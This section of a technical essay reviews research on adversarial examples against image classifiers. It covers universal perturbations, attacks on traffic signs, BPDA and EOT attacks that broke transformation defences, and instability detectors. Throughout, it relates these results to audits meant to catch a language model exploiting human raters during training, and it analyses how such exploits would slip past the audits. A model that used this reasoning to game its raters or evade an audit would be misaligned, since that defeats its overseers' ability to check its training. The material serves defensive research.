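"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed its patterns from 10,000 pictures and allowed each pixel to change by at most 10 steps. On 50,000 other pictures, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the classifier. These figures count every change of label, including any that corrected a mistake. A pattern computed from only 500 pictures still changed more than 30% of the labels, although the classifier distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object and at least half of them were missing from those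 500.

One pattern can do this because the classifier has similar weak points across pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the directions of the smallest label-changing change for each picture lie mostly within a small set of shared directions. If these directions were unrelated, a universal pattern would have to be at least ten times as large. For one classifier, a random pattern changed about 10% of labels, a random mixture of 100 shared directions changed 38%, and a pattern of the same size from the algorithm changed 85%.

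Retraining against known patterns helped only a little. A universal pattern had changed one classifier's answer on 93.7% of pictures. The experimenters trained that classifier further on correctly labeled pictures, about half of which carried one of ten universal patterns. A new pattern computed for the retrained classifier still changed its answer on 76.2% of pictures. After a second round of retraining, the figure was 80.0%.

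The 2018 version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* reports that, in preliminary experiments, universal perturbations were "not inherently robust to transformation", but it gives no figures. The two-pixel example shows why. Its weights are the same for every picture, so the fragile change works on every picture before a swap and on none after it. The robust change works on every picture in both cases.

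Text models have universal weaknesses too. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues searched for short sequences of words that push a model towards a chosen output when added to almost any input. Because words cannot change by small amounts as pixels can, the search used gradients to estimate which replacement words would help most on average over a batch of examples, tried the best candidates, and repeated. The resulting sequences were often strings that no person would write. They depended on particular words, which a paraphrase would usually remove, so an audit that rewords responses should do well against such sequences.

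### From one model to another

An attacker with only black-box access can compute a pattern on other models and hope that it transfers. Kurakin and colleagues showed that some of their printed pictures also fooled a phone app with a different classifier, although they did not measure how often. The table gives results from the experiments on universal perturbations, as the percentage of labels that changed when a pattern computed on one classifier was used on another.

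| Pattern computed on | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on GoogLeNet | Tested on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Patterns lose much of their effect on a new classifier, but they still affect it far more than random noise does. The classifiers were all trained for the same task on the same photographs, which probably helped the patterns transfer.

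An attacker can make a patch more likely to work on an unfamiliar model by optimising it on several models together. Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. The patch worked, but to be reliable it had to be much larger than an attack on a single known picture and model would need. The printed patch had some effect on another company's image-recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) later used the same method to make a set of patches for testing other classifiers.

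Cars on sale to the public are a harder test, because manufacturers keep their models secret and the sign classifier is only one part of the system. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car without access to its model. Attacks did much worse in a wider test by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The team tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four vehicle models from leading US brands, using published attacks that had already transferred between research models.

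Success on research models was a poor guide to success on any particular car. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the gap. When Wang and colleagues repeated three of the attacks on the original research models, two had success rates close to the published ones and the third had a higher rate. Some attacks did hide a sign from a vehicle every time, including one for which the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%.

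Memory seems to be part of the explanation. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they pass it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, so a 10% chance at each of the ten moments gives a 65% chance overall. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a published 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

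If an audit flags a response when any one of ten rewordings changes the verdict, an exploit must survive all ten to pass. As with the hidden sign, the calculation gives it a 35% chance. But an exploit that survives one rewording is probably more likely to survive the next, so its real chance would be higher.

### Why training rewards tricks that work on many prompts

Training a language model on human ratings averages over inputs by default, whereas the image attackers had to choose to do so. Because training maximises the average rating over all the prompts, a trick that works on many prompts raises that average through each of them.

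Suppose training uses 100,000 prompts and the model writes four responses to each. One trick adds 2 points on half of the prompts, and another adds 20 points on only ten prompts. If the model used each trick wherever it works, the first would add 400,000 points in total and the second 800. The model also has to produce a trick by chance before training can reinforce it. If each trick appears in one in 10,000 responses where it would work, the first will appear about 20 times and the second almost certainly won't appear at all.

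A language model can write something different for every prompt, so training doesn't force it to find one fixed pattern. But the same weights produce all its responses, and a habit that training reinforces on some prompts can spread to others. Similarly, the pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed from 500 pictures also worked on pictures the algorithm had never used.

Working on many prompts does not help a trick pass an invariance audit. A stock phrase might raise ratings on half of all prompts but lose its effect whenever the auditor rewords it. The model would learn it quickly, but the auditor would also have thousands of chances to catch it, and could pool results across responses to detect an effect too small to see in any one response. Pooling would not help detect a trick that adds the same 2 points to every version of every response.

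## How defences and detectors based on transforming the input were broken

Experiments had shown that cropping an adversarial picture or changing the viewing distance often restores the correct label, so an obvious defence was to make such a change to every picture before classifying it. Several groups built these input-transformation defences in 2017 and reported good results. Others built instability detectors, which compare a classifier's answers before and after a small change and flag the picture if the answers differ too much. An invariance audit makes the same comparison with human raters' answers. By 2020, attackers who knew how the defences and detectors worked had defeated the best-known examples of each.

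### What the defences did and why they seemed safe

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations.

- Cropping takes 30 random crops from a picture, enlarges them and averages the classifier's answers.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of eight levels.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail, as many cameras do when they save a photograph.
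- Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and computes a smooth picture that fits them.
- Quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. For each patch, a program finds the ten most similar ones in a database of a million and picks one at random.

Quilting sounds especially hard to beat because the rebuilt picture contains no pixels the attacker has changed. Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. Their gray-box attacker knows the classifier's weights but not that the defence exists.

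Guo and colleagues expected quilting and total variance minimisation to hold up even against an attacker who knew about them. It is hard to compute gradients through either one. Quilting, for example, makes a discrete choice of patches from a database, so a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't affect the choice. Both defences are also random, so the attacker must find one alteration that works on every picture the defence might produce. They thought this randomness was particularly important.

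They did not test this expectation. None of the attacks in their experiments accounted for the transformations, and they left attacks designed to do so for future work. Yet they had criticised other defences for failing Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. Their defence enlarges a picture 299 pixels wide to a random width of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position within a border of zeros that brings the width to 331. A single picture can come out in 12,528 ways. The defence needs no retraining, and it lowered the accuracy of the four classifiers they tried by between 0.7 and 2.7 percentage points on unaltered pictures.

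It also did well in a contest at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Xie and colleagues added their random steps to a classifier already trained on adversarial examples. Their entry scored 0.924 and came second of 107, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also records. A classifier trained on adversarial examples but without the random steps scored 0.773 and came 56th. Every entry faced the same 156 attacks, so the score is weak evidence of how this defence would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

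Xie and colleagues considered such an attacker. The strongest attack would have to fool the classifier under all 12,528 patterns at once. They called this "computationally impossible" and thought the search might never converge.

### Working backwards through a transformation

These defences all had what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. An attacker improves a picture step by step by following the gradient, and the defences left no useful gradient to follow. For random transformations, attackers could already use EOT, which averages the gradient over random draws. Transformations with no usable derivative required a new method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

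Suppose bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so that neighbouring levels are 1/7 apart. Pixel values of 0.40 and 0.41 both round to 3/7. The classifier receives the same image either way, so the derivative of its output with respect to that pixel is zero. The same is true of nearly every pixel, so the true gradient doesn't show an attacker how to change the image.

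Rounding hides the right direction from the attacker, but on average it does not shrink the attacker's effect. A value just below 0.5 rounds down to 3/7, and a slight push takes it up to 4/7. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 per pixel can push about 22% of the pixels across a rounding threshold (7 × 0.031). Each of those pixels then changes by 1/7, or 0.143, so the average change over all the pixels is 0.22 × 0.143 ≈ 0.031, the same as without rounding.

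BPDA recovers the direction with a simple approximation. Write g for the transformation and f for the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). A useful defence must keep the picture recognisable, which usually means that g(x) is close to x. A function that returns its input unchanged has a derivative of 1, so the attacker uses 1 as a stand-in for the derivative of g:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

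The attacker applies the real transformation on the forward pass and ignores it when computing gradients on the backward pass. If the transformation's output does not resemble its input, the attacker can replace it on the backward pass with any smooth function that approximates it. The gradients are then slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute on the forward pass as well, the attack worked far less well or not at all.

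Against a transformation that is both random and hard to differentiate, such as quilting, the attacker combines BPDA with EOT. The attacker runs the usual EOT loop but computes each gradient with respect to the transformed picture, then treats it as the gradient with respect to the picture before the transformation.

The approximation works because the defender has to leave the picture mostly unchanged. An auditor is similarly restricted, since a rewording must preserve whatever the rater is supposed to judge. The parallel is limited, though, because a paraphrase can preserve the meaning while sharing hardly any words with the original. Obstructing gradients would also never have protected an audit, because reinforcement learning can work from the ratings alone, without a gradient through the rater.

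### The results of the adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues first confirmed the reported strength of Guo's defences. The strongest defence kept a classifier's accuracy above 60% within the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. The adaptive attack then reduced that accuracy to 0%, and the classifier gave every altered picture the wrong label that the attackers had chosen. EOT alone defeated cropping, and BPDA alone defeated bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Defeating total variance minimisation and quilting required both.

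EOT alone was enough to break Xie's defence. Under the strongest attack in the original tests, the classifier still labelled 32.8% of pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0.0% while changing each pixel by at most 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabelled the picture in all 10 random trials.

That rule makes the result especially relevant to audits. A picture that fooled the classifier in 99% of trials would pass ten trials in a row only about 90% of the time, so a success rate of 100% means that the altered pictures were close to fully invariant under the whole family of transformations. The printed turtle, which kept its chosen label in 82 of 100 photographs, was far less invariant. But Xie's family was much narrower. It changed the size of a picture by about a tenth at most and never rotated it or altered its colours.

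The huge number of patterns did not matter, because EOT estimates an average from a sample. Similarly, an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. An auditor who generates thousands of similar rewordings gets little protection from their number alone.

The other defences in the ICLR 2018 case study also obstructed the gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Another defence switched off parts of the network at random. PixelDefend used a separate model to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby, which took so many steps of computation that the gradient became unusable. Of the seven defences that relied on obstructing the gradient, six had between 0 and 9% accuracy left when the attackers tested them without adversarial training. Defense-GAN, a method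 similar to PixelDefend, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits and so counted as partially broken. Athalye and colleagues also built deceptive pictures that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have left unchanged, but the real version was imprecise enough to disturb them.

### Why the original tests misled

Guo and colleagues had tested attackers who didn't know about the transformations, so their figures were accurate, but for attacks that were easier to defend against. Xie and colleagues came closer to testing an informed attacker, using attacks that allowed for no random pattern, one pattern, and 21 patterns made from five sizes and up to five positions. The table gives the accuracy of one defended classifier, Inception-v3, under three attacks. The first takes one large step, while DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack take many small ones and look for the smallest alteration that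 works.

| Patterns the attack allowed for | One large step | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| One | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| 21 | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

Athalye and colleagues explain that the last attack overfitted to its fixed set. The Carlini–Wagner attack cut accuracy to 0.6% on those 21 patterns, but the classifier was still right 62.9% of the time on patterns drawn at random from the full family. Xie and colleagues saw the same gap in a much smaller experiment, where a picture could sit in only four positions, one pixel apart. Carlini–Wagner pictures that fooled Inception-v3 almost every time in three positions usually failed in the fourth, where accuracy was 70.2%. This result is evidence only about attacks fitted to a handful of positions, though Xie and colleagues took it as evidence that changing the position protects a classifier.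 EOT avoids this overfitting by drawing new patterns at every step.

In hindsight, the figures contained two warnings. First, allowing for 21 patterns instead of one lowered accuracy by 34 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so allowing for more might have lowered it further. Second, the one-step attack, the crudest of those tried, did best. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign of an obstructed gradient, because many small steps should beat one large step when the gradient is useful. The sign is less clear here, since the one-step attack changed pixels by up to 10 intensity levels while the others stopped at the smallest change that worked. Other signs on their list are black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and attacks that fail even with an unlimited budget.

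Anyone who evaluates an invariance audit could make a similar mistake by collecting known exploits from existing models and counting how many the audit catches. Those models never trained against the audit, so a high count would be like the 97% in the first row of the table.

Defenders learned to test against informed attackers, but this was not enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen newer defences from leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers reported that the defence had survived an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues cut the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below what their inventors had claimed, using no new techniques, only attacks designed more carefully for each defence. They also found that attacks using only a classifier's scores or labels can do as well as attacks that follow the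 gradient, and better when a defence hides the gradient. This matters for the comparison with raters because training has access only to their scores.

One of the thirteen, ME-Net, works much like total variance minimisation. It deletes random pixels, reconstructs the picture, and trains the classifier on the results. Its inventors attacked it with BPDA, which left 35% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over 40 random deletions at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. They then attacked the classifier without any deletion or reconstruction and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, so most of the small robustness that remained came from training on transformed pictures, and transforming the input before classification added little.

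Secrecy might have helped some of these defences. Athalye and colleagues mention that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the process, a view Guo expressed in correspondence. A developer could keep the details of an audit from the people who train the model, but if the audit's results influenced training, they would still carry information about the audit.

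### The defence that held up

Adversarial training withstood the attacks in the case study by Athalye and colleagues. The method computes the most damaging alteration within the budget for each training picture, then adjusts the classifier's weights until it labels the altered picture correctly. It leaves the gradient intact for attackers to follow. Against alterations of up to 0.031 per pixel on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the adversarially trained classifier kept 47% accuracy. The attacks succeeded on many pictures but did not refute the inventors' claims. A related method also withstood the attacks, but its inventors had claimed much less, about 15% accuracy with half the budget.

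An accuracy of 47% is still poor for a classifier that faces a hostile user, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) reports that one network labelled 96.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also protects less well against kinds of alteration that were not used in training.

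Adding a transformation sometimes made adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under BPDA, well below adversarial training alone. Its inventors had trained the classifier against their own weak attack, so the training data didn't include the images a stronger attack would find. ME-Net also reduced the benefit of adversarial training. Its adversarially trained version kept 32% accuracy, while the same network without ME-Net keeps over 40%.

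The nearest equivalent for raters would be to show them strong exploits and teach them to judge those responses correctly. That would change the raters' judgment, whereas an audit only looks for signs that something is wrong.

### Detectors that look for unstable answers

Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed feature squeezing in 2017. Their detector simplifies a picture, for instance by reducing its bit depth, and runs the classifier on both versions. In its usual form, it adds up the differences between the two sets of label probabilities and flags the picture if the total exceeds a threshold:

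Σᵢ |f(x)ᵢ − f(s(x))ᵢ| > τ,

where s(x) is the simplified picture, f(x)ᵢ is the probability of label i and τ is the threshold. With scores from raters in place of probabilities and a rewording in place of s, this is the basic comparison in an invariance audit.

Roth and colleagues summarise reported results in which feature squeezing, with fewer than 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10, caught 100% of Carlini–Wagner pictures. It caught only 55% of pictures from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps and uses as much of the budget as it can, and 64% of PGD pictures on larger photographs. Its inventors used only handwritten digits to test it against attackers who knew about it, and found that it was not immune. Later in 2017, Warren He and colleagues attacked feature squeezing and two other combinations of defences directly, and fooled all three with small alterations.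 Citing that study, Athalye and colleagues observe that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part. An audit that both rewords and reorders responses may have the same weakness.

A second detector varied the network instead of the picture. It ran each picture through the network many times with random parts switched off, and flagged the picture if the answers varied too much. In a 2017 survey of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner rated this the only one they had not completely broken. Even so, an attack that averaged over the random choices fooled it 98% of the time on CIFAR-10.

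The detector in "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to the picture. Its statistic needs only a little arithmetic. A classifier gives every label a score and answers with the highest. Call the gap between the winning label and a rival the lead. The detector computes

drop = (lead without noise) − (average lead with noise)

for each rival, scales it by what is normal for that pair of labels, and flags the picture if any drop is too large. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, noise should reduce the lead of "cat" only slightly. Roth and colleagues found that for an altered picture, noise tends to push the scores back towards the correct label, even when it doesn't change the answer. The detector can therefore notice instability that a comparison of labels alone would miss, much as an auditor who compares scores out of 100 learns more than one who compares "good" and "bad".

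Roth and colleagues reported that, on CIFAR-10, the best network caught 99.1% of PGD pictures and raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary ones. On larger photographs, it detected at least 99.6%, with false alarms of 0.3 to 1.9%. They then tried an attacker who knew about the detector and averaged every step over 100 noisy copies of the picture, as in EOT. Detection fell to 71.4% and false alarms rose to 4.5%, but they still concluded that even an informed attacker could not evade the detector.

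### Deceptive inputs that are as stable as ordinary ones

Tramèr and colleagues worked out why averaging over noise had not been enough. The detector compares the wrong label's lead with and without noise, and EOT affects only one of them. An attack that maximises the wrong label's advantage produces a lead far larger than any seen in ordinary pictures. Adding noise then reduces that lead sharply, although the wrong label stays well ahead. An attack that looks for the smallest alteration has the opposite problem, because its lead is so small that noise removes it. The table shows this with invented numbers and a detector that flags any drop above 3.

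| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 7 | 1 | No |
| Smallest alteration that works | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 | Yes |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | Yes |
| PGD with averaging over noise | 30 | 22 | 8 | Yes |
| Matched to an ordinary picture | 8 | 7 | 1 | No |

Tramèr and colleagues got the result in the last row by changing the attack's objective. They picked an ordinary picture with a different label, such as a photograph of a dog, and altered the cat picture until its scores for all the labels matched the dog's. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered pictures. When they also averaged the objective over noise, the detector caught none, so it flagged altered pictures less often than it mistakenly flagged ordinary ones.

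They also tried a version of the detector with ten kinds of noise. Before the attackers added averaging, it caught 10% of the matched pictures, compared with 17% for the version with one kind. Each extra test can raise a false alarm, so the designers had to make every test more lenient to keep the total false-alarm rate constant. Auditors who add more rewordings face the same trade-off.

An exploit of raters could be caught the way PGD was. Suppose it adds 40 points to a response's rating under the original wording and 20 points under every other. It works under every wording, but an auditor who flags gaps of 15 points or more would catch it. An exploit that adds 15 points under every wording leaves no gap. The audit would therefore reduce the exploit's gain without eliminating it, because it limits how much the gain varies between wordings but doesn't directly limit its size.

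In 2019, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a detector that tried to close the gap from both sides. It runs two tests, and as Tramèr and colleagues describe them, it rejects a picture if either of these holds:

1. Random noise changes the label probabilities by more than a threshold.
2. An attack on the picture needs more than a set number of steps to change its label.

The first test checks whether random noise changes a picture's label. Attackers had already beaten an earlier defence based on the same idea by making pictures with very confident wrong labels, which random noise could not shift. The second test counts the steps a deliberate attack needs to change the label, and it catches those pictures because their confident labels take many steps to change. Ordinary pictures pass both tests because their labels withstand random noise but change quickly under a deliberate attack. Hu and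 colleagues tried an adaptive attack with four terms in its objective. At one budget, it succeeded 8.5% of the time in one version and over 32% in another.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that four terms were too many to optimise at once, and also found that the attack code left out a standard step, so they used a simpler search. They first made a picture that the classifier confidently mislabelled, which passed the noise test but failed the other. Then they blended it with the original photograph, using less or more of the original depending on which test the blend failed, and halved the range of blends each time. Usually, some blend passed both tests and still had the wrong label. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on larger photographs, and the detector flagged none of the altered pictures.

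For both detectors, the successful attackers looked at which quantities the detector measured and chose an objective to suit. An earlier attack by the inventors had done much worse in each case. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues also got past a detector based on the distances between a picture and its neighbours, which had stopped every adaptive attack its inventors tried. They did so without taking the detector into account, by altering pictures to make the classifier more confident in the wrong labels. The detector passed 97% of these altered pictures as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

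One detector among the thirteen partly held up, and it did not rely on instability. It used a separate adversarially trained model for each label to recognise pictures with that label. At a 5% false alarm rate, the accuracy of the better of its two versions fell from 55% under the inventors' attack to 37% under the new one. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could push accuracy much lower. The remaining robustness again came from adversarial training, but it was less than adversarial training gives an ordinary classifier.

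### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

In 2022, Florian Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial examples is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it seems, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a detector passes all ordinary pictures, and the classifier labels them correctly. Suppose also that for every picture within a distance ε of an ordinary one, either the detector flags it or the classifier labels it correctly. Then the two together can correctly label any picture that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2.

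1. Search all the pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the detector passes.
2. Answer with the classifier's label for that picture.

The search always finds a picture, because the original picture x is within ε/2 of z and the detector passes it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x and has passed the detector, so by assumption its label is correct. The argument also covers imperfect detectors. If attackers can beat the detector on 10% of pictures, they can beat the resulting classifier on at most 10%.

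This search covers far too many pictures for anyone to run it in practice. Tramèr used the theorem to check claims about 13 detectors. For most of them, the reported performance implied that a classifier far more robust than any known one was possible in principle. That makes the claims suspect, though not necessarily false.

The same reasoning applies to raters if an exploit is an edit to an honest response and the size of edits can be measured. An audit that caught every exploit up to a certain size could be used to recover correct verdicts for exploits half that size, by searching nearby versions of the response until one passed the audit and accepting the raters' verdict on it. If the raters are wrong in the same way about all of those versions, no such audit can exist. However, the theorem concerns the worst exploit anyone could construct, and an audit that falls well short of that standard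 can still catch most of the exploits that training produces.

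## What larger and more random transformation families change

Xie and colleagues' random resizing and padding barely changed how a picture looked. A defender could blame the failure on this narrowness and try a much more varied family of transformations, as Edward Raff and three colleagues did in 2019 with a defence called the Barrage of Random Transforms.

### The Barrage

The Barrage draws several transformations at random from a pool of 25, which includes blurs, added noise, colour shifts, crops and JPEG compression. It applies them in random order, each at a random strength. Five transformations can be chosen and ordered in 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 ways, or about 6.4 million, ignoring the strengths. The classifier labels several transformed copies of the picture and answers with the most common label. Raff and colleagues reported that the Barrage had 24 times the accuracy of adversarial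 training under attack.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner re-examined the defence three years later in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022). The original test had included an informed attacker who used BPDA, for which Raff and colleagues trained a small neural network as a smooth substitute for each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence and attacked it on Imagenette, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. The table shows how the defence's accuracy depended on how the attacker computed gradients.

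| Gradient used by the attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Through the trained imitations | 52.3% |
| Ignoring the transformations on the backward pass | 36.5% |
| Exact where possible, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

Using the imitations worked worse than using none. The imitations were small networks in which each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within about ten positions, but cropping a picture 224 pixels wide can move a pixel much further. The attack also passed gradients through several imitations in a row, so one bad imitation could spoil the result.

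The remaining weakness might have come from a poor choice of transformations, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defence of this type they could. They took 33 transformations, all with exact gradients, and searched automatically for the probabilities and strengths that best resisted attack. The tuned defence labelled 89.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. The standard EOT attack reduced accuracy to 70.8%, but a new attack with the same perturbation budget reduced it to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing randomly among ten labels.

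### How randomness slows an attack

The new attack also averages over random transformations, but it copes better with noise. In a wide family, different transformations give very different gradients, so an average over a few of them is a poor estimate of the true average. For smooth, convex problems, the error of a step-by-step search after T steps shrinks roughly as

1/T + s/√T,

where s measures how much the gradient estimates vary. When s is large, the second term dominates, and halving the error takes four times as many steps. Halving s has the same effect as taking four times as many steps. Neural networks are not convex, so the formula is only a guide, but the attacks that worked best in these experiments did have the least variable gradients.

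Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the noise in several ways. They averaged the classifier's scores over the transformations before computing its error, which they measured as the gap between the scores of the best wrong label and the correct one. They gave less weight to the parts of the network whose gradients varied most across transformations. They also used an optimiser that combines several running averages of past gradients, so that random errors at different steps tend to cancel. The optimiser mattered most, cutting accuracy to 23% without the new measure of error, whereas the other changes without any running average cut it only to 51%.

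Even this attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas ten are usually almost enough against a classifier without randomness. The defence therefore looked strong to anyone who stopped early or used standard tools. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, left 85.5% accuracy on the tuned defence even when it averaged over ten transformations at each step. An auditor could make the same mistake with a wide range of rewordings. If few exploits appear early in training, there may be no more to find, or the training may not have found them yet.

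The defence did better on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, where it kept 29.9% accuracy under the new attack. But two adversarially trained classifiers with no random transformations kept 45% and 47% on CIFAR-10, and 37% and 33% on Imagenette. Adding adversarial training to the tuned defence raised its accuracy to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues think the attack was too slow to produce strong training examples, because they could run only 50 steps for each.

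### The earlier defences were barely random

The earlier defences had much less randomness than their inventors believed. In 2022, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, re-examined five defences, including Guo's, Xie's and Roth's noise detector. Attackers had defeated all five by averaging over many random draws at every step. Gao and colleagues repeated the attacks with a single draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps. The success rates, which had all been 100%, now ranged from 96.1% to 100%. The new attack on Xie's defence used 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. The one on Guo's used 1,000 instead of 30,000 and succeeded 99.0% of the time.

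Another test used a simple defence that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. An attack with 50 steps and one rotation per step did as well as one with ten steps and five rotations per step. Each attack produced some wrong label every time, and a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker 99% of the time.

These simpler attacks still average over the transformation family, but they spread the averaging over the whole search by using a new random draw at every step. This works partly because the noise term in the error formula depends only on the total number of draws. Averaging n draws at each of T steps reduces s to s/√n, so the noise term becomes s/√(nT). Ten draws at each of 100 steps reduce that term as much as one draw at each of 1,000 steps.

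Explicitly averaging over several draws per step began to help when the transformations were more random. Against a defence that added heavy noise to every picture, 100 steps with ten draws each produced the attacker's chosen label 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. When training a language model, one random rewording per response might be enough to average over an audit's whole family of rewordings, because training involves so many responses.

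### Why the protection shrinks as the classifier adapts

Heavy transformations also make ordinary pictures harder to recognise. Designers usually deal with this by retraining the classifier on transformed pictures, but Gao and colleagues argue that the retraining undoes the defence. If a classifier F becomes perfectly invariant, so that F(t(x)) = F(x) for every picture x and every transformation t, then any altered picture that fools F also fools it after every transformation. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, their shorter account for general readers, describes this retraining as teaching the model to ignore the transformations.

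They work through an example in which each input is a single number. Half the inputs belong to class +1 and half to class −1, and each class is normally distributed around its label with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier outputs +1 whenever the number is above zero. The attacker can shift a number by up to ε, and the defence then adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ before classification.

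The example has four stages and uses ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, with Φ(z) denoting the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

1. Without the defence, the classifier is right on Φ(1) = 84.1% of inputs. The attacker moves each input 0.5 closer to the wrong side, which leaves Φ(0.5) = 69.1%.
2. The defence moves the centres of the classes to 2 and 0 and raises the standard deviation to √2. With its threshold still at zero, the classifier is right on 92.1% of class +1 but only 50% of class −1, or 71.1% overall. Under attack, it is right on 60.9%.
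3. Retraining moves the threshold to 1, halfway between the new centres. Accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, or Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8% under attack.
4. The classifier now takes a majority vote over many random draws. The added noise cancels out, and it gives the same answers as in stage 1.

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack.

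| Stage | Right before attack | Right under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defence without retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defence with retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Robust accuracy is highest before retraining and falls back to its original level once the classifier is perfectly invariant. The apparent benefit is misleading, because at every stage the defended classifier gets no more inputs right under attack than the undefended one. Before retraining, it misclassifies half of class −1 even without an attack. About two thirds of its correct answers are in class +1, which the defence has moved away from the threshold, so a shift of 0.5 changes fewer of them.

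For this setting, Gao and colleagues prove that the defence adds strictly less robustness as the classifier becomes more invariant, whether the classifier gets there by moving its threshold or by voting over more draws. The theorem does not cover photographs, so they tested the same idea on Imagenette with up to six of the Barrage's transformations. Retraining raised accuracy on unaltered pictures above 90%, but the attack then succeeded nearly every time. When the defence was strong random noise, attackers hardly ever got their chosen label before retraining, but they got it much more often afterwards.

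Random transformations can still hinder an attacker who does not know them and can make only a few queries, because they add noise to the answers and the attacker then needs more queries to find what works. The trade-off also complicates auditing raters, because an audit cannot detect anything in raters whose verdicts already don't depend on wording.

### Purifying pictures with diffusion models

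Gao and colleagues suggested that a better defence would change the classifier's answers only on altered pictures. Diffusion purification aims to do this by adding random noise to a picture and then restoring it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The noise should drown out the attacker's alteration, and the restored picture should look natural enough for an ordinary classifier to recognise without retraining. Too little noise leaves part of the alteration in place, and too much destroys details that the classifier needs.

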